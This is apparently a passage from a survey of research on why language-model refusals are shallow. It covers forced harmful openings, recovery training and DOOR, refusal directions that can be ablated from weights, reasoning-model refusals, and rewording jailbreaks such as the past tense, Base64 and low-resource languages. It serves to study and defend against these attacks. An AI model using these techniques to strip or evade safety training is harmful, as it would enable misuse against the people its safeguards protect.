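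Training a model to reason over written rules begins with imitation, and developers filter out poor reasoning. The model therefore probably sees few examples of reasoning that starts out unsafe and then corrects itself, as in the third step. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that models rarely change course, even with hundreds of tokens of reasoning in which to do so. They studied four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier could predict from the activations at the first reasoning token whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The word at that position was little help in predicting this.

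Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. They measured how undecided the outcome still was with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2, about the value expected if every fragment led to the same outcome 95% of the time. Switching reasoning on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

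Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision can be reasonable, because many requests are obvious from the start. They didn't test here whether the model could recover from a forced opening, so it may still be able to. But the length of a chain of thought is clearly poor evidence of depth. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes several reasoning models in which the internal signal for refusal persists during the reasoning, then drops sharply at the tokens that close it, just before the answer. Shallowness in the first few tokens can't explain that failure.

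### Training the model to recover

The most direct repair is to train on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in front of half of the refusals, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse from that point. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. When the first forty tokens of a harmful answer were forced, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Under an attack that appends optimised text to the request, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Training used a plain imitation loss, so the choice of examples made the difference. The repaired model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

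Later tests found limits to this repair. Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful text at random points inside a refusal. After recovery training, 50 tokens of harmful text gave an ASR of 9.0% at the start of the answer but 22.3% in the middle. When they trained on harmful text at varied positions, the figures were 11.0% and 3.4%. Zhang and colleagues forced much longer openings on a Gemma-2-9B model with recovery training. After 500 tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary model refused almost none. They conclude that recovery training merely moves the point of failure deeper into the answer. This slightly understates the benefit, since the model still refused about half the time even though its training examples were probably much shorter.

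Preference training needs a different repair. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace the problem to the weight that DPO gives each pair:

w = r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

Here r_s and r_h are the ratios π/π_ref for the safe and the harmful answer. This is the weight that shrank as the margin grew in the wallet example. At β = 0.5, the value used in their experiments, a margin of 5 reduces the weight from 0.5 to about 0.08, even if the margin grew only because the harmful answer became less likely. DPO can therefore stop reinforcing the refusal before the model has learned it. Zhao and colleagues also warn that probability can shift from the refusal to answers outside the pair.

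Their alternative, DOOR, separates the two jobs:

L_DOOR = −log π(y_s | x, first k tokens of y_h) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π(y_h|x)/π_ref(y_h|x)))

The first term is imitation of a refusal y_s after a harmful opening of random length k, and its push on the refusal doesn't shrink as the gap grows. The second term makes the harmful answer y_h less likely. A weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on the tokens that turn an answer round, such as "cannot". The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows:

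| Training | ASR, forced opening | ASR, optimised text added | ASR, multi-turn conversation | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Imitation with recoveries | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Imitation with recoveries achieved most of the gain against forced openings, and DOOR added less than two points. The KL divergence after DPO stayed mainly in the first few tokens, while recovery training spread it more evenly. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding harmful openings to DPO's training data made it considerably more robust. Part of any difference between DPO and imitation therefore depends on which examples each one gets, so these results don't establish that DPO is the shallower method.

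Any-Depth Alignment, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does not change the model's weights. Chat models mark the start of each reply with a few formatting tokens, and refusal training always has the model refuse right after them. The method inserts those tokens again at intervals during the reply and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens each time. If the model refuses, the system stops the answer. When the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer were forced, this raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from almost zero to between 79% and 94%. So the model could still refuse deep into a harmful answer when the context looked like the start of a new reply.

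In a second version, a linear classifier reads the activations at the inserted tokens and stops the answer if they indicate harm. It caught at least 99.7% of the same cases and wrongly stopped only 0.4% of the safe requests in XSTest. It also kept working after fine-tuning on harmless data, which had cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% within 50 steps. But the classifier is a filter that uses the model's activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

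### Moving the decision to an assessment stage

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from the University of California, Davis and Microsoft Research, instead uses the short stretch of text that decides whether a model refuses. The model first assesses what the user wants, then writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then replies. The team trains it with GRPO on multi-turn conversations in which attackers spread a harmful request over several messages. In one version, the reward is 1 if the final decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

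With this rule, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies in 90.4% of attack conversations, averaged over five test sets. The rate was 59.9% for the original model, 69.4% after DPO on the same data and 75.9% after imitation. Instructions to assess and decide, without training, raised the rate only to 66.3%, so most of the improvement came from the reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the decision line but kept the assessment, the model was less safe against human attackers than the original model.

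The KL divergence between the model before and after this training, given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. In effect, shallowness had moved from the opening words of a refusal to the stage where the model decides. Ma and colleagues suggest that this removes the single weak point of shallow alignment. Their own interventions give some reason to doubt this, because overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, although training had made the reply more resistant. An attacker who can write the model's opening could presumably write its decision too.

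The training also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3-8B, a larger side effect than the "modest" one the paper describes. Because the attack conversations followed fixed scripts, the results don't show how the model would do against someone who adapts to its assessments.

### Shallow in tokens and shallow in understanding

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use "shallow" differently. They argue that models often reject harmful requests without understanding why the requests are harmful, which leaves the models open to indirect or deceptive phrasing. Their claim is about what triggers a refusal, while Qi and colleagues' claim is about how far into an answer the training reaches. In the burglary example from the first section, the model that completed a compliant opening was shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense,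 and the one that reacted only to the word was shallow in Hu, Datla and colleagues' sense.

Training a model to recover from forced openings may not protect it against other attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, recovery training cut Llama-3-8B's failure rate from 54.7% to 7.1% under forced openings but hardly changed it in multi-turn conversations, where the harmful aim emerges gradually. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that rewrites the request. It succeeded on 92% of requests to the ordinary Gemma-2-9B and on 94% after recovery training.

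The success of the linear classifier in Any-Depth Alignment suggests that the reverse also happens, with models continuing a harmful answer even though their activations clearly distinguish it from a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have an innate sense of harmfulness. A more cautious reading is that the activations contain easily extracted information about harm. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers, and it may rely on topic or style as much as on information about why an answer would be harmful.

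## Refusal as a direction inside the model

A classifier that reads a model's activations can show that they contain information about harm, but not that the model uses this information to refuse. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations disables most of its refusals. They took this as a sign that current safety training is brittle.

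### Finding and editing a direction

The activation for one token at one layer is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed way of changing all the numbers together.

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference-in-means method. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

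r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. They read the activations at the formatting tokens between the request and the answer, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. Each combination of layer and token gives a different r, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with few side effects.

To induce refusal, they added r to an activation x:

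x′ = x + r

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted the part of x that lies along it. This is called projecting out, or ablating, the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂. After the subtraction, it is zero for every request, harmful or not.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 3) while harmless ones averaged (1, 0). The difference r is then (4, 3), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). A request for help with a burglary, at (6, 2), has a component of 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 along r̂, close to the average harmful request's 5.8. Projecting out r̂ moves the activation to (6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6), which reduces that component to 0 and leaves the part at right angles to r̂ unchanged. A request for a cake recipe, at (0, 1), has a component of only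 0.6 along r̂. Adding r moves it to (4, 4) and raises the component to 5.6, so the later layers receive a signal typical of a harmful request.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Projecting out the refusal direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

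Other abilities changed little. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before the edit. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because some of the questions resemble ones that models refuse.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal, meaning that the models largely stop refusing harmful requests when it is removed and refuse harmless ones when it is added. These results cover only two particular edits, so they don't show whether other directions would have the same effects or what this direction represents. The researchers acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

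They classed six of the models as aligned by fine-tuning and seven as aligned by preference optimization, and found such a direction in all thirteen. Its presence therefore doesn't indicate which of the two methods a developer used, although Nguyen and colleagues found that different training can change the way it points.

### Several directions with a shared effect

Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They kept the model fixed and adjusted r until adding it produced refusals, removing it produced harmful answers, and removing it on harmless requests changed little. They then looked for whole cones of such directions, which consist of every combination

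r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably, especially in small models. One possible reason is that activations in small models contain fewer numbers, with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

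Directions at right angles can still affect each other. In the two-dimensional example, removing r̂ left the rest of the activation unchanged, but this holds only within one layer. Later layers combine the numbers in non-linear ways, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction in an early layer could weaken another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several refusal directions passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded more often as more of these directions were removed together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original difference-in-means direction.

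These directions seem to contribute separately to refusal, each enough that removing it matters. If they were redundant copies of one mechanism, removing a single direction would have little effect because another could fully take over.

Models can also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

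Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect. On a test set where Gemma originally refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests, adding any one direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. One direction produced refusals that mentioned not being human, and another produced refusals that cited safety or the law. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found separate directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to harm, and steering with them changed the reasons given in the responses.

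Joad and colleagues describe the shared effect as a single control knob. But differences are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, although the researchers report a similar trade-off at weaker settings. There were also exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which left refusal rates at about 50%.

Removing directions gave different results. In Gemma, projecting out any one of the 11 directions reversed at most 14.1% of refusals on a mixed set of requests that ought to be refused, and most reversed less than 5%. A direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together reversed 81.1%. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that all refusals share a core of internal features and that each kind also has features of its own. They also report that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile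 with the mixed set, where removing the same direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals. The adding experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a shared effect than the removal experiments are for any particular account of refusal's components.

Evidence from the weights also suggests that refusal depends on several interacting parts. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. In one of the two model pairs, copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, restored 27 of 30 refusals, while copying the attention layers, which move information between tokens, restored 10. The most useful block to copy was layers 8 to 11 in both pairs, but adding further blocks sometimes reduced refusals.

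### Recognising harm and complying anyway

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer had activations like those of other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, just before the answer, their activations were like those of requests the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused requests at the second. In Llama 2, a harmfulness direction taken from the first position and a refusal direction taken from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

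They then asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction thus pushed the models towards words of refusal even when those gave the wrong answer, while the harmfulness direction changed their judgement of whether the request was harmful. This is stronger evidence than the clusters because the experiment changed the activations instead of only reading them.

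A refusal therefore depends on at least two steps. The model has to represent the request as harmful, and then use that representation when it generates the start of its answer. If the second step fails, the model can comply even though its activations still represent the request as harmful.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals while its activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted simple classifiers to the activations of eight chat models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 retrained versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer,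 they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions whose refusals had weakened. The activations there had shifted most for requests the model complied with.

Part of this shift was unrelated to harm, since a classifier for request length also got worse at the same position. But the harm signal tracked the loss of refusal much more closely than the length signal did.

Rewording can interfere with either step. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Requests that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Automatically reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. A high reading on a refusal direction therefore does not guarantee a refusal, even though adding such a direction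 artificially may be enough to cause one.

Once the model was writing its answer, both signals returned, strongly for the persona and reworded requests and more weakly for the code. By then the model had usually committed to complying. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the opening of a response.

### Models that reason first

A model can write in its chain of thought that a request is harmful and still comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) uses the term in its title for cases where the model clearly understands that a request is harmful but rationalises fulfilling it. The reasoning also adds a lot of text between the request and the answer, all of which can influence whether the model refuses.

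Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this influence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 harmful requests that it refused and steered its activations away from refusal:

| Chain of thought | Steering | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, held fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
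| Written again under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Copied from the steered run | No | 48% |

The original reasoning supported refusal, and when it was left in place, steering often failed to overcome it. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, that reasoning supported compliance and pushed the model in the same direction as the steering. The last row shows that the new reasoning had a large effect even after the steering stopped.

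The 70% is harder to interpret because the comparison has no run that removes the reasoning without steering, so some of those reversals may come from the missing reasoning alone. All the results also come from one model. Still, the gap between 39% and 94% is good evidence that the chain of thought is part of how this model refuses.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point in the reasoning where the decision to refuse or comply forms. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, with up to five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the request alone did not always determine whether a model refused.

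They then took 32 requests per model for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, and sampled new continuations after each sentence of the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.00 and 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained by deliberative alignment, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

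Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate reasoning may learn to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't serve the same function. That would be an effect of the training method, but the two models also differ in size and base model. The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B comes only from requests chosen because their outcomes varied. On a different selection of requests, Ri and colleagues could often predict this model's refusals from the first reasoning token.

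Studies disagree about when the refusal signal fails. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that poorly aligned models lost the signal at the end of their reasoning, while better-aligned ones such as Qwen3 showed little or no drop. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a drop at the first reasoning token in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding a refusal direction at that token cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 7.4% in the Llama version and from 49.2% to 15.0% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version.

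The beginning of the reasoning clearly affects safety in these models, but the drop may not indicate a decision, because the models usually began with words such as "Okay" even when they later refused. The two studies also measured refusal differently, one with a trained classifier and the other with directions taken from related chat models.

Removing a direction has less consistent results and more side effects in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried two directions per model, one from the end of the prompt and one from the reasoning, on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. With the more effective direction, the average StrongREJECT score rose to 0.89 for the distilled Llama, 0.82 for the distilled Qwen, 0.60 for Qwen3-8B and 0.56 for GPT-OSS-20B. The edits typically reduced performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

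GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained on safety rules, had the lowest score, but Qwen3-8B scored only 0.04 higher without any reinforcement learning of its own. With so few requests, that difference is too small to attribute to deliberative alignment.

### From one direction to a fragile refusal

A refusal that disappears when someone removes one direction may still be hard to defeat by rewording the request. In the burglary example from the first section, the model that recognises burglary in any wording could rely on a single direction to refuse, while the model that reacts only to the word could rely on several.

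Arditi and colleagues edited models' weights so that the models could no longer produce the refusal direction, and compared the attack success rate of this edit on HarmBench with that of attacks through the prompt. Their results show how far robustness to weight edits can differ from robustness to prompt attacks.

| Model | Human-written attacks | Automated rewording | Direction removed, system prompt kept | Direction removed, no system prompt |
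|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1% | 7.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 28.4% | 58.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 42.2% | 54.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Without a system prompt, the edit worked about as well on Llama-2 7B as on Qwen 7B. But human-written attacks almost never worked on Llama and succeeded more than a quarter of the time on Qwen. The comparison is imperfect because those attacks ran with the system prompt, and Llama might resist them less without it. However, anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for that attacker.

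The Llama results also weaken the claim that refusal requires this direction. With its system prompt, the edited 70B model carried out only 4.4% of the harmful requests, so something other than the removed direction must have kept it from complying.

A better argument for linking the two kinds of robustness is that text in the prompt can suppress the same directions that an editor would remove. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that an optimised string of text drew attention away from the harmful request and left the refusal signal close to its level for a harmless one. They studied only one such string in one model. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised text to suppress one of their independent directions, and the attack succeeded 36% of the time. A refusal that depends on few directions could therefore be easy to attack through the prompt, provided ordinary rewording can suppress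 those directions too.

Changing how a model represents harm and refusal can also make it more robust to rewording. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests activated the representations of harm and refusal together, before and during the answer. This cut the average attack success rate over four prompt attacks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. But their training also included ordinary imitation of refusals, which may account for part of the gain. They did not design the method to resist edits to the weights.

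These results do not show which training method makes refusal more robust. Arditi and colleagues class Llama 2 as aligned by preference optimization and Qwen as aligned by fine-tuning, but the two families also differ in base model, training data and system prompt. Any of these differences could explain why the table appears to favor preference training.

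## What a refusal must have learned to survive rewording

A refusal survives rewording if it depends on what a request is for and not on how someone phrases it. Researchers call this property invariance. For two wordings x and x′, it means that

P(refuse | x) ≈ P(refuse | x′) whenever aim(x) = aim(x′)

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that the probabilities the model gives to all possible answers should stay about the same when a request is reworded. Neither condition is enough by itself, because a model that refuses everything would meet both. The model also has to change its answer when the aim of the request changes but the wording hardly does.

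### When rewording changes the aim

Translating a request or replacing a word usually preserves its aim, but turning a request for instructions into a question about history may change it. Someone who asks how burglars opened locks in the 1920s might want to learn to pick locks or might be writing a novel, and a good answer for the novelist need not contain anything a burglar could use. A model that refuses the direct request and answers the historical one in general terms has done nothing wrong. But if its answer contains a working method, it is as dangerous as an answer to the direct request.

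Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests to five models in plain English and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A judge model rated 92% to 94% of the first three kinds of rewording as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 62% of the indirect questions, compared with 71% of the originals, but it also gave fewer harmful answers (7.3% compared with 14.9%). Some of the indirect questions had probably become easier to answer safely, so the lower refusal rate alone doesn't show that the model was less safe. A test of invariance therefore needs to check whether each reworded request keeps its original aim and what the model wrote, as well as whether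 it refused.

The most dangerous form varied by model. But between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other form. Leaving out the rewordings that had lost the original intent barely changed the results. Chance doesn't explain them, because no safe answer became harmful when Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models the original wording five times with random word choice turned off.

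### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why a model might refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these goals conflict. Suppose a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign and tells the model to open with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and text that begins this way seldom turns into a refusal. The effect is like that of a forced opening, except that the model writes the opening itself. When the researchers asked for "Hello!" instead, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers.

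The second reason is mismatched generalization. A model learns far more from its pretraining text than its safety training covers, so it can understand requests it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded the stop-sign question in Base64, a standard scheme that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. Large models had learned Base64 in pretraining, but their safety training probably contained no requests written that way. Claude v1.3 answered the encoded question, although it had refused the plain version.

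Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the test requests against the GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023. Those models are out of date, but researchers still use the distinction. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies requests that claim an educational or research purpose as a case of competing objectives.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would solve neither problem, because scale doesn't remove a conflict between training goals, and a larger model may understand even more kinds of request that its safety training doesn't cover. More varied safety data is the obvious remedy for mismatched generalization. It may also help with competing objectives, since ordinary training data lacks examples of responses that open eagerly and then refuse. When Qi and colleagues added such examples, attacks that force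 the opening of a response worked far less often, so the two causes overlap.

### The past-tense gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion classed their past-tense result of 2024 as mismatched generalization. The rise from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o is hard to interpret, because it took twenty tries per request. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

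1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewording has an independent 10% chance of getting past a refusal, at least one of twenty will succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A model that refused nine rewordings out of ten could therefore have produced the same 88% success rate as GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused far less often than that, answering 57% of the requests on the first try. But if every try had had an independent 57% chance, twenty tries would have succeeded on practically all the requests, and 12% were still refused. Some requests must have been much harder to disguise than others. The attack worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because the words that give those requests away remain in any tense.

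The effect of changing the tense depended on the tense and the model. Future-tense rewordings worked on 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while past-tense rewordings worked on 53% of requests to Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past tense may work better because the training data contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because the models treat questions about the past as more innocent.

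They then tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, paired each with the same one-sentence refusal, and trained the model to imitate them, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. The test used 50 other requests:

| Refusals in the training data | ASR, past tense, 20 tries | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
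| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples with the simplest method was enough to remove the weakness, but the model then refused many more harmless requests on similar topics. The refusals carried over to new topics, but it is unclear whether they would carry over to other kinds of rewording, because training and testing both used past-tense questions written by the same program.

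Newer models are still vulnerable to past-tense rewording. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested eleven models on one past-tense version of each of the same 100 requests. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests for GPT-4o, 56% for GPT-5 and 65% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and the average across all eleven models was 59%. The judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so these rates may be too high, and they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 rates. Within the study, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on these requests and on a second set (74% against 62%), but better on a third (45% against 61%). GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

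Xu and colleagues also had a second copy of each model rate a different set of 100 requests for harmful intent. The copies let through fewer than 2% of the plain requests but 75% of the past-tense ones. They were asked only to rate the requests, not to fulfil them, so competing objectives can't easily explain these misses. It seems more likely that the models don't detect the harmful aim in a historical question, or that the question is ambiguous enough to be reasonably read as harmless.

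### Coverage as a rival explanation

These results suggest that how well a refusal survives rewording may depend less on the training method than on which rewordings the training data covers. On this view, a model refuses harmful requests phrased in the past tense if it has learned from examples of refusing such requests, whether through imitation, preferences or some other method.

The 2024 results fit this explanation fairly well. The past-tense attack worked on models trained by imitation and human feedback, and on 98% of requests to R2D2, which had also been trained against optimised strings of text. It worked on 78% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned to reason over written rules, though the answers often contained less usable detail. Optimised strings developed on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o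 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the past-tense attack. GPT-4o's developers had apparently protected it against a known attack but not against a new one.

A single model can also be robust to one kind of rewording and not to another. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to between 4% and 7% of requests in every form they tried, including Chinese. When requests were put in the past tense, a single try got a harmful answer from GPT-4o more than half the time in both studies that tested this. The requests and judges differ between studies, and the past tense changes a request's apparent aim more than a paraphrase does. Even so, the training method can't explain a gap this large within one model.

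Coverage must mean more than having the same wording in the training data, since no developer could write down every rewording. Refusals learned mainly in English often work in other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same concept in similar ways across languages but has to represent the past and present tenses differently. If so, a refusal would spread to requests whose internal representations are close to those of the training examples, however different the words.

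That spread doesn't reach every language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was about 8% in English and other widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese. It was above 70% in languages with less training text and reached 100% in Yoruba. The training method is the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

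In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, simple classifiers could still use the model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even where attacks often succeeded. The model represented the harm, but the signal was too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the harm signal itself became very weak in the later layers. This may have more to do with how little of these languages the model learned in pretraining than with its refusal data. The 100% success rate for Yoruba is probably too high, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, and a model that misunderstood the request could produce such a reply.

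### Training for invariance directly

If coverage alone explained robustness, two methods that learn from the same rewordings should be equally robust. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, here a plain harmful request x that the model already refuses and a disguised version x̃ that it may answer. It trains the model to respond to x̃ as it does to x.

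In the imitation version, the model's own refusal of x becomes the sample answer for x̃. In the on-policy version, the model being trained writes an answer to x̃, and a frozen copy that sees only x scores every token of it. Training reduces the difference

δₜ = log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_frozen(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the disguise leads the model to open with "Sure". The model gives that word a probability of 0.5, and the frozen copy gives it 0.01. The difference in log probability is log 50, or about 3.9, so training makes "Sure" less likely. If both would refuse in the same words, the difference is close to zero and training changes little.

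Both versions learned from the same 100 pairs, with guidance from the same original model. The researchers first tested three models with a fixed set of disguised requests that the models hadn't been trained on. Before training, 32% to 38% of these requests succeeded. Afterwards, the rates were nearly the same for both methods, at 0%, 4% and 0% for imitation and 0%, 0% and 1% for on-policy training.

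Imitation and on-policy training differed more clearly on a harder test, in which the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model, to search for disguises that still worked. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests to the untrained models, an average of 5% after imitation and almost none after on-policy training. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 12% after imitation and 0% after on-policy training. The paper's abstract reports an average defence rate of 87% for imitation, rather than the 95% implied by these detailed results, so the gap may be larger.

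Most of the improvement came from adding disguised examples, which cut the attack's success by about 90 points even with plain imitation. The training method made a smaller difference that a fixed test would have missed. After imitation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also refused far more harmless requests and scored below 10% on three tests of general ability, while on-policy training preserved much more of that ability. Han and colleagues did not compare either version with RLHF, DPO or training on a safety reward. The two versions' training data was also not quite the same, since the on-policy model also learns from its own answers.

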